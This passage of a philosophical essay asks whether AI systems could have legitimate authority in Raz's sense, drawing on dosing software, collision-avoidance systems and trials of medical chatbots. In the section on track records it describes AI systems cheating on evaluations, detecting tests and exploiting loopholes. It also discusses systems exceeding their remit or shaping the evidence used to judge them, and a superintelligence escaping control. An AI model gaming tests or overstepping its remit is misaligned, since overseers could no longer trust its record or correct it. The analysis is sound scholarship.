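Some parts of a career do need coordination, however. In the United States, medical graduates and hospitals rank each other, and a computer program matches them. Both sides agree beforehand to accept the result. The program applies a published procedure to these rankings, and it determines where a trainee surgeon will work but not whether she becomes a surgeon. Raz could accept that such a result binds her and still deny that any system could have authority over her choice of profession.

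**A nation's budget.** Parts of a budget resemble the dosing problem. There is a right answer to how much a fuel tax will raise next year, and a system that forecasts it better than the finance ministry could usefully set the figure that every department has to use. Somebody also has to set how much tax each citizen owes, but that need is no reason to prefer an AI system if a parliament already meets it. The system would have to help citizens more than the parliament does.

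The choice between spending on hospitals and spending on pensions is harder. If the two are incommensurable, the system has no superior answer to offer, however capable it is, but somebody must still choose. Raz's independence condition concerns whether deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. A citizen has only one vote among millions on a budget, so on a narrow reading of the condition she arguably loses very little if the system decides. Hershovitz would answer that she loses her part in a decision that citizens make together as equals. Raz could accommodate this by stretching the condition to count a share in collective decisions as part of deciding for oneself. He would also have to stretch it to explain what is wrong with Coercia, Himma's country of competent officials who despise their subjects.

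### Whether an AI system can give an order

AI systems may not be able to issue directives at all. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, complain that philosophers have argued about whether AI should make law and mostly neglected whether it can. They take two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives to the people concerned, and those people must be able to tell what the directives are without weighing the reasons behind them.

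An instruction to take 5 milligrams on Tuesday meets both requirements. An instruction to take whatever dose best balances the risks of clotting and bleeding fails the second, because Ruth would have to do the balancing herself. A long chatbot answer that lists considerations on each side would often fail it too.

Rabanos and Spaić add a third requirement, that an authority must be able to *issue* directives, and many philosophers think this takes an intention. Owens includes an intention in his definition of commanding, and Raz thought that legislators make law only by expressing an intention to make it. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models have no intentions. They tested a February 2024 version of ChatGPT, so their findings about what such models can do are old, and whether any AI system has intentions is still disputed. Their main argument does not depend on the answer, because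 they think law does not need an intention behind it.

In November 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire law from his 49-word prompt. The city's 35-member council had passed it without knowing this. The councillor intended to make a law and change how people behaved, but nobody had intended the particular wording before ChatGPT produced it. It still seems to be a law, and the Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona's theory offers an explanation. He held that a legal rule works as an imperative without depending on anyone's will, once the recognised procedure has labelled it "law".

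Rabanos and Spaić then imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and agrees at a meeting to live by it. Children learn from the book and the chieftain settles disputes with it. One day a tribesman discovers that the book came from a field in the woods, where a thousand cats jump on typewriters while a man collects the bits that make sense. The tribesman runs home shouting that the tribe has no law.

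He is surely wrong, and the story is good evidence that a text can become law without an author who meant it to. But it doesn't show that the cats have authority. If the rules bind the tribe's members, they do so because the tribe adopted the book. If the man in the woods left a second volume, nobody would have to follow it until the tribe adopted it too. Similarly, the council in Porto Alegre made law out of text that ChatGPT wrote.

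A closer parallel to the hospital's announcement would be a tribe that agreed in advance to follow every future volume. Its members might then have a duty to follow the latest volume as soon as it appears. But the duty would still depend on the agreement, and we would naturally describe the cats as supplying the content of rules the tribe had imposed on itself.

Himma has a stricter account of authoritative orders. In *The Nature of Authority*, he says they must come from a personal and rationally competent being, under a claim of right that is plausible because it rests on a system people accept. The hospital might supply the accepted system, but the dosing software is not a personal being. Himma presents this as an account of how people use the word "authority", and he accepts that such truths can change when usage changes. He also says his theory about sanctions explains every item on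 his list except the requirement of a personal being, so that requirement needs separate support. If people got used to speaking of AI authorities, a theory based on usage might have to include them, but it would not follow that anyone had a duty to obey them.

### Answering to a machine

For Darwall, authority involves accountability, so if the system had authority over Ruth, it would be entitled to demand an explanation when she missed a dose. A programmer can easily make it display the question "Why did you not take your tablet?", but it is much less clear that Ruth would wrong the system by ignoring the question, the way she might wrong a medical officer who asked it.

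Adams's requirement that a commander accept responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Software can produce a sentence accepting responsibility, but if a bad dose killed a patient, it could not resign, pay compensation or feel ashamed. Rost argues that legislators can keep a central bank in check partly by replacing the people who run it, and that there is no close equivalent when the decision-maker is not a person.

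However, Adams applies his conditions to institutions as a whole. The hospital can accept responsibility, compensate patients and withdraw the system. Ruth would then answer to the hospital for missing her dose, and Adams and Darwall could both accept that the hospital had authority over her. The system would be how the hospital reached its decisions. This arrangement works less well if responsibility is divided. Stone and Mittelstadt note that several parties may hold power through a single system, including the firm that designed it and the staff who use it. If each blames another when a dose is wrong, Ruth has nobody to answer or complain to.

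### A voice in the cockpit

Pilots already follow instructions from machines. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their units exchange signals to coordinate, and a recorded voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mainly schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the systems' instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided about 1,100 feet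 lower. All 71 people on board died.

Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet beneath it. If both crews had followed their systems, the Tupolev would have passed above. German accident investigators found that the international rules on the systems' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection and the system as an additional aid.

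The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has since clarified that pilots must follow the system even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft that is following its system until the crew reports that the danger has passed.

Raz's theory explains this rule well. A crew has only a few seconds and may not know what the other crew is doing, so it will avoid collisions better by following the system than by trusting its own judgement. The system has an advantage over the controller because it instructs both crews at once and each can count on the other to hear the matching instruction, even though the system's plan is not always better.

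Wolff could accept most of what the rule requires. A pilot who hears "climb" can infer that the other crew is probably hearing "descend", and that descending would be dangerous no matter who told her to do it. But the system's designers assume that she will begin to respond within about five seconds, which leaves no time to work this out. She must have decided during training to do what the voice says. If Wolff counts that as her own decision, he needs to explain why Ruth's decision in January to follow the medical officer for a year was different. He might point out that the international procedures preserve the pilot's authority to choose whatever action best averts a collision, so she keeps the final say, although she should almost never use it.

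It makes most sense to say that the authority belongs to the aviation authorities, who direct pilots to do what the TCAS voice says, and not to the machine. The voice is like a traffic light that changes when sensors detect a car. Lazar offers a test for a related question, whether a computer system holds power itself or is a tool of those who do. A system very likely holds power if it can substantially affect people, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. TCAS fails this test because it runs on fixed instructions that engineers wrote and regulators approved. The units had also worked just as well before the rule about following them became clear, and that had not settled whether the Tupolev's crew ought to follow theirs.

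Rabanos and Spaić could describe the case differently. They hold that legal authority always depends on a rule that confers it, and that its holder need not have intentions. On that view, the aviation rules might have made TCAS a minor legal authority. The pilot has the same duty on either description, but the choice between them matters after an accident, when someone has to answer for a bad instruction.

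Newer collision-avoidance systems, known as ACAS X, are a little less like the traffic light. Engineers specify how likely various events are and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer then calculates the best instruction for every situation in advance. No human wrote a rule telling this crew to climb. Regulators can still test the calculated instructions before approving them, and the system does not change them during the flight, so it remains under human control. A system that kept learning after approval would be harder to describe as a tool.

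Collision avoidance is also an unusually favourable case for machine authority. Both crews want the same thing, the instruction is simple, and everyone soon knows whether it worked, none of which is true of a budget.

### Kind masters

In 1970, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people might, with luck, survive as their pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which one party dominates a person if it can interfere in her choices without having to respect her interests as she sees them. A dog with a gentle owner may roam the whole house, but only because the owner allows it.

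Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI system would be a dictator even if it were friendly and interfered only for our good. He holds that people under another's power are free only if they can challenge its use and ultimately stop it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm us would not be enough, according to Sparrow, because our freedom would require that it be unable to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

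Defenders of Raz can answer that Sparrow is writing about the ability to interfere and Raz about the right to direct, and that either can exist without the other. The hospital can switch its dosing system off, so the system might have authority over the nurses without dominating anyone. A superintelligence might dominate everybody without issuing any orders, by controlling what they could buy, read or unlock. Raz could agree with Sparrow that nobody should build such a superintelligence.

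This answer works better for the dosing system than for a superintelligence that does issue orders. On Raz's theory, the superintelligence would lose its authority as soon as following it stopped serving people's reasons. People would then have no duty to obey it but might be unable to resist. Raz could treat this danger as a reason not to rely on the system in the first place, since people deciding whether to follow an authority should consider what may happen later. But he would then be treating domination as a risk, whereas Sparrow thinks we would be unfree even if the risk were zero.

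That standard is hard to accept without exceptions. Lazar, who worries about the power of AI systems as much as Sparrow does, sets it aside because he thinks we can't eliminate every possibility of domination and shouldn't try. He prefers to ask how likely wrongful interference is, but he doesn't think a low risk is enough to make power legitimate.

### The right procedure and the right people

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern must use their power for good ends, use it in the right way, and have a right to use it. The right way includes staying within set limits, following public rules consistently and giving people a chance to challenge decisions. He thinks competence doesn't give anyone the right to govern, and that when the stakes are high, that right has to come from the people governed, through democratic processes.

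Lazar adds that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether all this is happening. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, but she cannot show that she is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give her authority and failed.

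Raz's knowability condition gives the same result, but Raz wants people to be able to know that they would do well to follow the constable, while Lazar wants them to be able to know that the town appointed her and that she is acting within the rules. If the hospital's patients could check that the dosing system chose excellent doses, Raz's condition would hold. Lazar would also want to know who had decided how much bleeding was worth risking to prevent a clot, and whether anyone had authorised them to decide it.

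Lazar also thinks that unauthorised power wrongs the whole community. Ruth may have no complaint if she gets the right dose, but her fellow citizens may have one if a private company has quietly taken over decisions that belonged to them. His example is the system Apple and Google designed during the COVID-19 pandemic, which contact-tracing apps had to use on most phones. The companies gave up some public health benefit to protect privacy. He argues in *Automatic Authorities* that the choice was not theirs to make, even if they struck the right balance.

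Raz has two replies. The first is that fair procedures often matter because they lead to better decisions. Patients who can challenge a dose will expose mistakes that would otherwise continue, so people may well do worse by following a system that allows no appeals. This makes the value of procedures depend on their results, which Lazar would reject. The second reply is that authorisation alone cannot make directives binding. If a town voted to obey a dosing system that chose numbers at random, the vote would not give anyone a duty to swallow the tablets. Lazar can accept this, because he also requires power to serve good ends.

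The disagreement is about whether good results are ever enough without authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with Lazar. They say that writers on automated decisions too often treat accuracy, expertise or efficiency as enough for legitimacy, when none of these explains why these particular people are entitled to decide. Raz could reply that he does not rely on accuracy alone, because he also requires the independence condition to be met. This reply is fair for decisions about careers but less convincing for a budget, unless the condition covers what citizens decide together.

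In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar says that power exercised through algorithms can be proper if it meets his standards, and that we should not simply eliminate it. His position is therefore not a form of anarchism. On his view, a parliament could authorise an AI system to set the fuel tax, provided that citizens could find out how the system worked and challenge the results.

### Systems whose reasoning nobody can follow

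Rost considers a system far more capable than any human institution. To give it the best chance, he imagines one with a limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its powers. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

He assesses this arrangement on six criteria, drawn mostly from political theory: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience to failure. He finds that it has deep problems on four of them. Better institutions might limit the system's scope and keep its failure from spreading. But he thinks legitimacy and domination need new theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

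Rost illustrates the assumption with central banks. Even if a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governors and decline to reappoint them, so a weakness in one check need not spread to the others. But if an AI system's overseers could no longer judge its work at all, they would learn nothing from its explanations, couldn't question it usefully, and wouldn't know when to replace it, so all three checks would fail together.

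A proposal fails Rost's test if it falls short on any one of the six points, and he admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. He also distinguishes reasoning that we cannot inspect because we lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow. He says his verdict on legitimacy would have to change if a superintelligence's reasoning turned out to be only the first kind.

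Incomprehensible reasoning is a problem for theories that require rulers to justify their decisions to citizens in terms the citizens can accept. It is not in itself a problem for Raz, since Ruth never had to follow the medical officer's reasoning either. Rost objects to Raz that people couldn't assess the system's record. The system would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it might influence the measures by which people judged it. Raz could reply that his theory already excludes this case, because such a system would fail his knowability condition and so would have no authority.

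That reply does not address how a limited system might expand. Rost describes a legislature that gives the system a second task, and later a third, because it handles treaties well. In a crisis, the system acts outside its powers, and the legislature approves the action afterwards because it worked. Each step may be sensible and properly authorised, but local and national governments end up with little left to decide. Ruth faced the same danger with her twenty delegations, and each of the legislature's steps could likewise be legitimate under Raz's piecemeal approach. To object to the result, Raz would have to say how much of its own affairs a community needs to run, which his conditions for legitimate authority do not cover.

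## Whether people could know that an AI system deserves obedience

Ruth's hospital tells her that its dosing system keeps patients' blood in the safe range on more days than patients manage by themselves. On Raz's theory, this could give Ruth or her nurses a duty to follow the system only if they could find out through reasonable inquiry whether the hospital's claim is true. Otherwise the system would be in the same position as the gifted clerk.

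### How much inquiry is reasonable

Raz thought people should inquire more when more depends on having the right authority. A check takes time, so it is worth making only if it prevents a bigger loss on average. Suppose one hospital computer system in twenty has a serious fault, which a careful check would reveal. A faulty system for sending appointment reminders would waste an hour of Ruth's time, so a check would be worth up to three minutes. A faulty dosing system might put her in hospital for 200 days, so a check would be worth up to ten days.

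High stakes make the condition more demanding for the subject, but they can make it easier for an authority to satisfy. If someone's credentials take a week to verify, it is reasonable to spend that week before starting a year of dangerous treatment, and doing so would reveal that the person is competent. It would not be reasonable to spend a week checking a museum attendant's credentials before following an instruction about an umbrella, so an attendant whose credentials were equally obscure would have no authority to give that instruction.

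Ruth can't run a clinical trial, and a patient who arrives at the hospital bleeding can't read the results of one. Reasonable inquiry must therefore include relying on what other people have found out, often before the need arose. Otherwise hardly anyone would be subject to a medicines regulator's authority. But Ruth needs some reason to trust the people who inquired.

### Placani's three objections

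In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) argues that a subject could know that Raz's conditions held and still not know that the authority was legitimate. She relies on a distinction Raz also drew between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to act on the assumption that it is true. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but will not act on that belief until she has checked. People can also accept what they don't believe, as when scientists base their research on a theory they think is false.

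Placani thinks the normal justification condition supports only acceptance. If Ruth will do better by treating the medical officer's orders as binding, she has a reason to act as if the officer had authority. That reason is practical, like the money her uncle offered her for believing in bad air, and is not evidence that the officer has authority.

Raz could answer that, on his theory, the officer has authority because Ruth would do better by following her, on a matter where doing better is more important than deciding for oneself. If Ruth knows this, and the theory is correct, she knows that the officer has authority, and there is no further fact for her to find evidence of. Someone who thinks she still lacks knowledge must have another idea of legitimacy in mind, perhaps Darwall's or Himma's, and should defend that idea.

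The objection is harder to answer if meeting Raz's conditions does not always make an authority legitimate. As Placani notes, Raz accepted in 2010 that other moral considerations might also matter. Ruth might then know that the conditions held without knowing whether something else cancelled the officer's authority. But people face this kind of uncertainty about most duties. James knows that he ought to help Tom move house, although he couldn't list everything that would release him from his promise.

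The second objection concerns the independence condition. In his 2006 article, Raz conceded that people sometimes cannot compare the importance of conforming to reason with the importance of deciding for themselves. He called the result "uncomfortable", because it is then undetermined whether they are subject to an authority. Placani infers that they cannot know whether the independence condition holds.

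But if neither consideration is more important, the condition fails, as it did for the careers service, and Ruth is not missing any fact. If there is an answer but Ruth can't work it out, the knowability condition rules out an authority that would otherwise be legitimate. Raz can accept this too, but governments and AI systems will have less authority as a result.

Placani's third objection is that Raz never fully explains what he means by "right reason", the standard that an authority is supposed to help people meet. People who want to test an authority will choose different standards according to their values and traditions. They may also be unable to tell how the authority reached its decisions. In her example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member cannot tell from the rule which considerations the board weighed, or how heavily, and so may not know whether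 the ban was right or whether the board's rules are generally any good.

Part of this objection is easy to answer. Pre-emption restricts what members do, not what they think about, so they can still compare the number of accidents before and after the ban. They don't need a theory of right reason to know that it is bad when a child drowns. Similarly, Ruth and a neighbour of another religion can agree that a stroke would be bad for her, and that a system does well in that respect if it prevents strokes.

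The objection is much stronger when people disagree about what counts as doing well. Suppose an AI system moves money from pensions to hospitals. As it predicted, pensioners live on less and patients get their operations sooner. Two citizens could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the system had helped them act on their reasons. Further accurate predictions of this kind would not settle the question. Placani says she does not aim to refute Raz's theory, and her third objection is best read as showing that many political authorities will fail his test.

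### Judging a guide on a subject one doesn't understand

People gain most from guidance on subjects they know little about, but those are also the subjects where they are worst at judging a guide. Ruth needs the dosing system mainly because she can't reliably tell a good dose from a bad one.

The usual answer is that Ruth can judge the system by its results. She can't work out the right dose, but she can tell whether she is bleeding, and a blood test can show whether her blood is clotting too fast. Results from many patients are better evidence than her own experience, since one patient may just be lucky.

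Records are least informative about rare disasters. If a system makes no fatal mistake in its first 100 cases, its rate of fatal mistakes could still be almost 3 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a fatal mistake. A large hospital might collect that many in a few months, but a government that passes one budget a year would need 3,000 years.

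Outside testers can collect longer records than Ruth can and look for faults that the system's owner would prefer to ignore. But Ruth must then decide whether to trust the testers, who are another set of guides. This series of guides can end if somebody compares the system's work with results that ordinary people can recognise, and others are free to repeat the comparison.

Rival experts can also help, since disagreement between them is a warning, as Lange noted. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right nearly 99 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, Ruth learns nothing from their agreement and should still expect them to be right 90 per cent of the time. Systems that learned from much of the same text may well share mistakes, so a second opinion from a doctor could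 be more useful to Ruth than one from a second AI system, even if the doctor is less accurate.

### How people do with AI systems and without them

Most tests of AI systems measure how well a system does by itself, whereas Raz's test concerns how well people do when they try to follow the system. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, compared eight physicians with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI systems on 150 invented primary-care cases. It did not test physicians or patients working with a system, so its results could not show whether anyone would do better by following one.

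Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did make that comparison. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

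When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The chatbots alone chose the right next step in 56.3 per cent of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

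Some of the failures came from what users told the chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Users also had trouble picking out good suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and 38.7 per cent of the conditions that users finally listed were correct.

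These chatbots resembled the malaria expert whose prescriptions nobody could read. They had the medical knowledge, but people who tried to use it did no better, so the chatbots would have failed Raz's test for these people on these tasks. Exam scores would not have revealed this. On some scenarios, the chatbots scored over 80 per cent on related medical exam questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of their users reached the right answer. Simulated users did better than real ones, and their results were only weakly related to what real people did.

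The models in the trial are old, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer advice, but higher exam scores alone would not show this. The trial also provides little evidence about Ruth's dosing system, which uses blood tests and does not need her to describe her symptoms.

Following an AI system is easier when the question and possible answers are fixed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question, the physician saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. She judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change her own.

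The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The researchers' counts imply that CORA gave the right answer in 644 of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always adopting its answer. The counts also show how the physicians would have done if they had adopted its answer only when they thought at least one source supported it.

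| Policy | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Adopt CORA's answer only when a source seems to support it | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always adopt CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |

In 219 decisions, either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 (78 per cent), which is close to the invented figure for the medical officer in her disagreements with Ruth. Even in the disagreements where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25.

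This looks like a case where the normal justification condition holds and people could know that it does by reading the results. However, the study had no group that simply looked at the questions a second time, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Real patients also don't arrive with a list of possible answers. A physician who saw only her own 16 questions would have had too little evidence to learn how far she could trust CORA, and would have needed the figures for the whole group.

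### Whether people are willing to hand over decisions

Whether people are willing to rely on a system is separate from whether they have good grounds to. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied what 121 people in the US and UK wanted from AI advisers. After completing a questionnaire that measured their values, participants read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, with replies from three advisers. One recommended the choice that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same choice for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice.

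Participants choosing an adviser to ask picked the third 40 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others. They then considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing how the advisers would handle them. For these tasks, their preferences moved towards the adviser that shared both their values and their choices. They could also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about whom to let draft a message and 38 per cent about whom to let act for them. Only the choices about consulting and acting used the same tasks.

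People have reason to be more cautious about letting an adviser act than about asking its opinion, since they can ignore an opinion. This fits Raz's idea that people should inquire more when more is at stake. But participants were willing to let an adviser act in 62 per cent of choices, after reading only eight short replies from it. They had no record of how its advice had turned out, and the dilemmas had been chosen because reasonable people could disagree about them.

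The choices were hypothetical, and letting an adviser act is not the same as obeying it. But the study suggests that when people can't judge an adviser's results, they may judge it by whether it shares their values and how it reasons from them. This gives them some evidence of whether it would serve their reasons, but eight well-written replies are weak evidence of what it would do when screening job applicants.

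### Track records that are hard to read

Ruth could look up tests of an AI system, as she looked up the medical officer's record, but the results may be hard to interpret. Suppose a system completes 80 of 100 test tasks but cheats on 30 of those 80, for example by reading the answers in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Its score is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success and 50 per cent if it counts as failure. If the testers leave those 30 tasks out, the score is 50 out of 70, or about 71 per cent. Ruth could not tell from any of these figures how well the system would do at work where it had no chance to cheat.

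The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A medical officer might also behave better during an inspection than on an ordinary day, but inspectors can ask her patients what she is usually like. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is to keep measuring what happens to people who use it, preferably in comparison with people whom the hospital randomly assigns to care without it.

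People need to know whether an AI system stays within its remit, as well as whether it is competent, because an authority's orders bind only within its remit. If Ruth's dosing system chose excellent doses but sometimes also changed her other prescriptions, a record of its doses would not reveal the problem. She would need separate evidence that it left the other prescriptions alone.

The system's maker might find such a fault in its own tests before any hospital used the system. Patients would learn of it only if the maker told the hospital or published the results, which is another reason to want outside testers.

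Records also go out of date. By the time Bean and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, people could choose newer chatbots than those it tested. A medical officer changes too, but usually slowly enough that last year's record is some evidence about this year's orders. If a hospital replaces its dosing software every few months, a long record could combine the short records of several different programs. To know whether the current software deserved to be followed, patients would need to know how much it differed from the earlier programs.

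### Beliefs that the system itself produces

Suppose Ruth asks the dosing system why she should follow it, and a half-hour conversation convinces her that she should. Even if she is right, it isn't obvious that she knows it.

Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. This gives people a reason to examine carefully how they came to accept an AI system's authority, though it doesn't show that a system could talk them into accepting it.

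Ruth should ask whether the system would have convinced her even if it had been bad at choosing doses. If so, her belief is true only by luck, like that of a soldier who happens to choose the gifted clerk. Raz called such beliefs "haphazard".

People can still learn from a system that it deserves to be followed. If the system directs Ruth to a trial by an independent hospital, and she reads the trial or asks her doctor about it, she relies on the hospital's evidence. Her belief can count as knowledge even though the system led her to it, as long as the system could not have produced equally convincing evidence if it had been unreliable.

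This protection is weaker if the system chooses what evidence people see. On questions that three physicians rated in the CORA study, the system was right 92.9 per cent of the time if most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time if not. But when a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where one of CORA's sources seemed to support it, and in only 2 of the 25 where none did. There were few such cases, but Chanda and colleagues reasonably regard this as a safety risk.

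Raz's condition requires only that people *could* find out whether an authority deserves obedience, however they actually came to believe that it does. So the dosing system may have authority over a patient who follows it because of its charming manner, if a good trial of the system is available. The danger is greater if the system can also shape the trials, the news reports and the patient's idea of a good result. She could then check the system only against things it had influenced, and could not find out whether it deserved her obedience. Raz would have to say that it had no authority over her, even if it had persuaded her that it did.

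### Where people can find out

The condition is easiest to satisfy when the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times, the results appear quickly, and people agree which results are bad. Choosing doses of a blood thinner is one example, because a blood test shows within days whether the dose was too high, and a hospital can randomly assign some wards to follow the system and others to continue as before. If an independent group runs the comparison and repeats it whenever the software changes substantially, Ruth can find out what she needs to know by reading the results or asking someone who has read them. Aircraft collision avoidance also satisfies the condition, because regulators can test fixed instructions in huge numbers of simulated encounters. Some systems that read medical scans could satisfy it too, provided the tests measure how well doctors do when they use these systems.

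People can also find out whether a chatbot gives the public useful medical directions. The chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues didn't. A newer chatbot might do better, but someone would have to test it with real people, and the result might hold for minor illnesses but not for emergencies.

It is much harder to know whether a general-purpose system deserves obedience across many subjects. Its record in coding is poor evidence of how it would direct a hospital, and its record in a hospital would not show whether it would interfere in patients' finances. Current methods of testing can't establish that it deserves obedience across so many subjects, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects a test. People could still know that it had authority over a narrow task within a larger job if someone had tested it on that task and could stop it from doing anything else.

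A career takes decades to turn out well or badly, and nobody can compare it with the one she didn't choose. A careers system might have data on how satisfied thousands of other people were, but Ruth would still have to judge whether she shared their idea of a good working life. Decisions about going to war are too rare to provide a useful record, and the results of one war may be a poor guide to the next.

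If an AI system drew up a national budget, the finance ministry could compare its forecast of fuel-tax receipts with what the tax raised. After some years, citizens could know whether the system's forecasts were better than the ministry's own. They could not learn in the same way whether it had divided the money fairly between hospitals and pensions.
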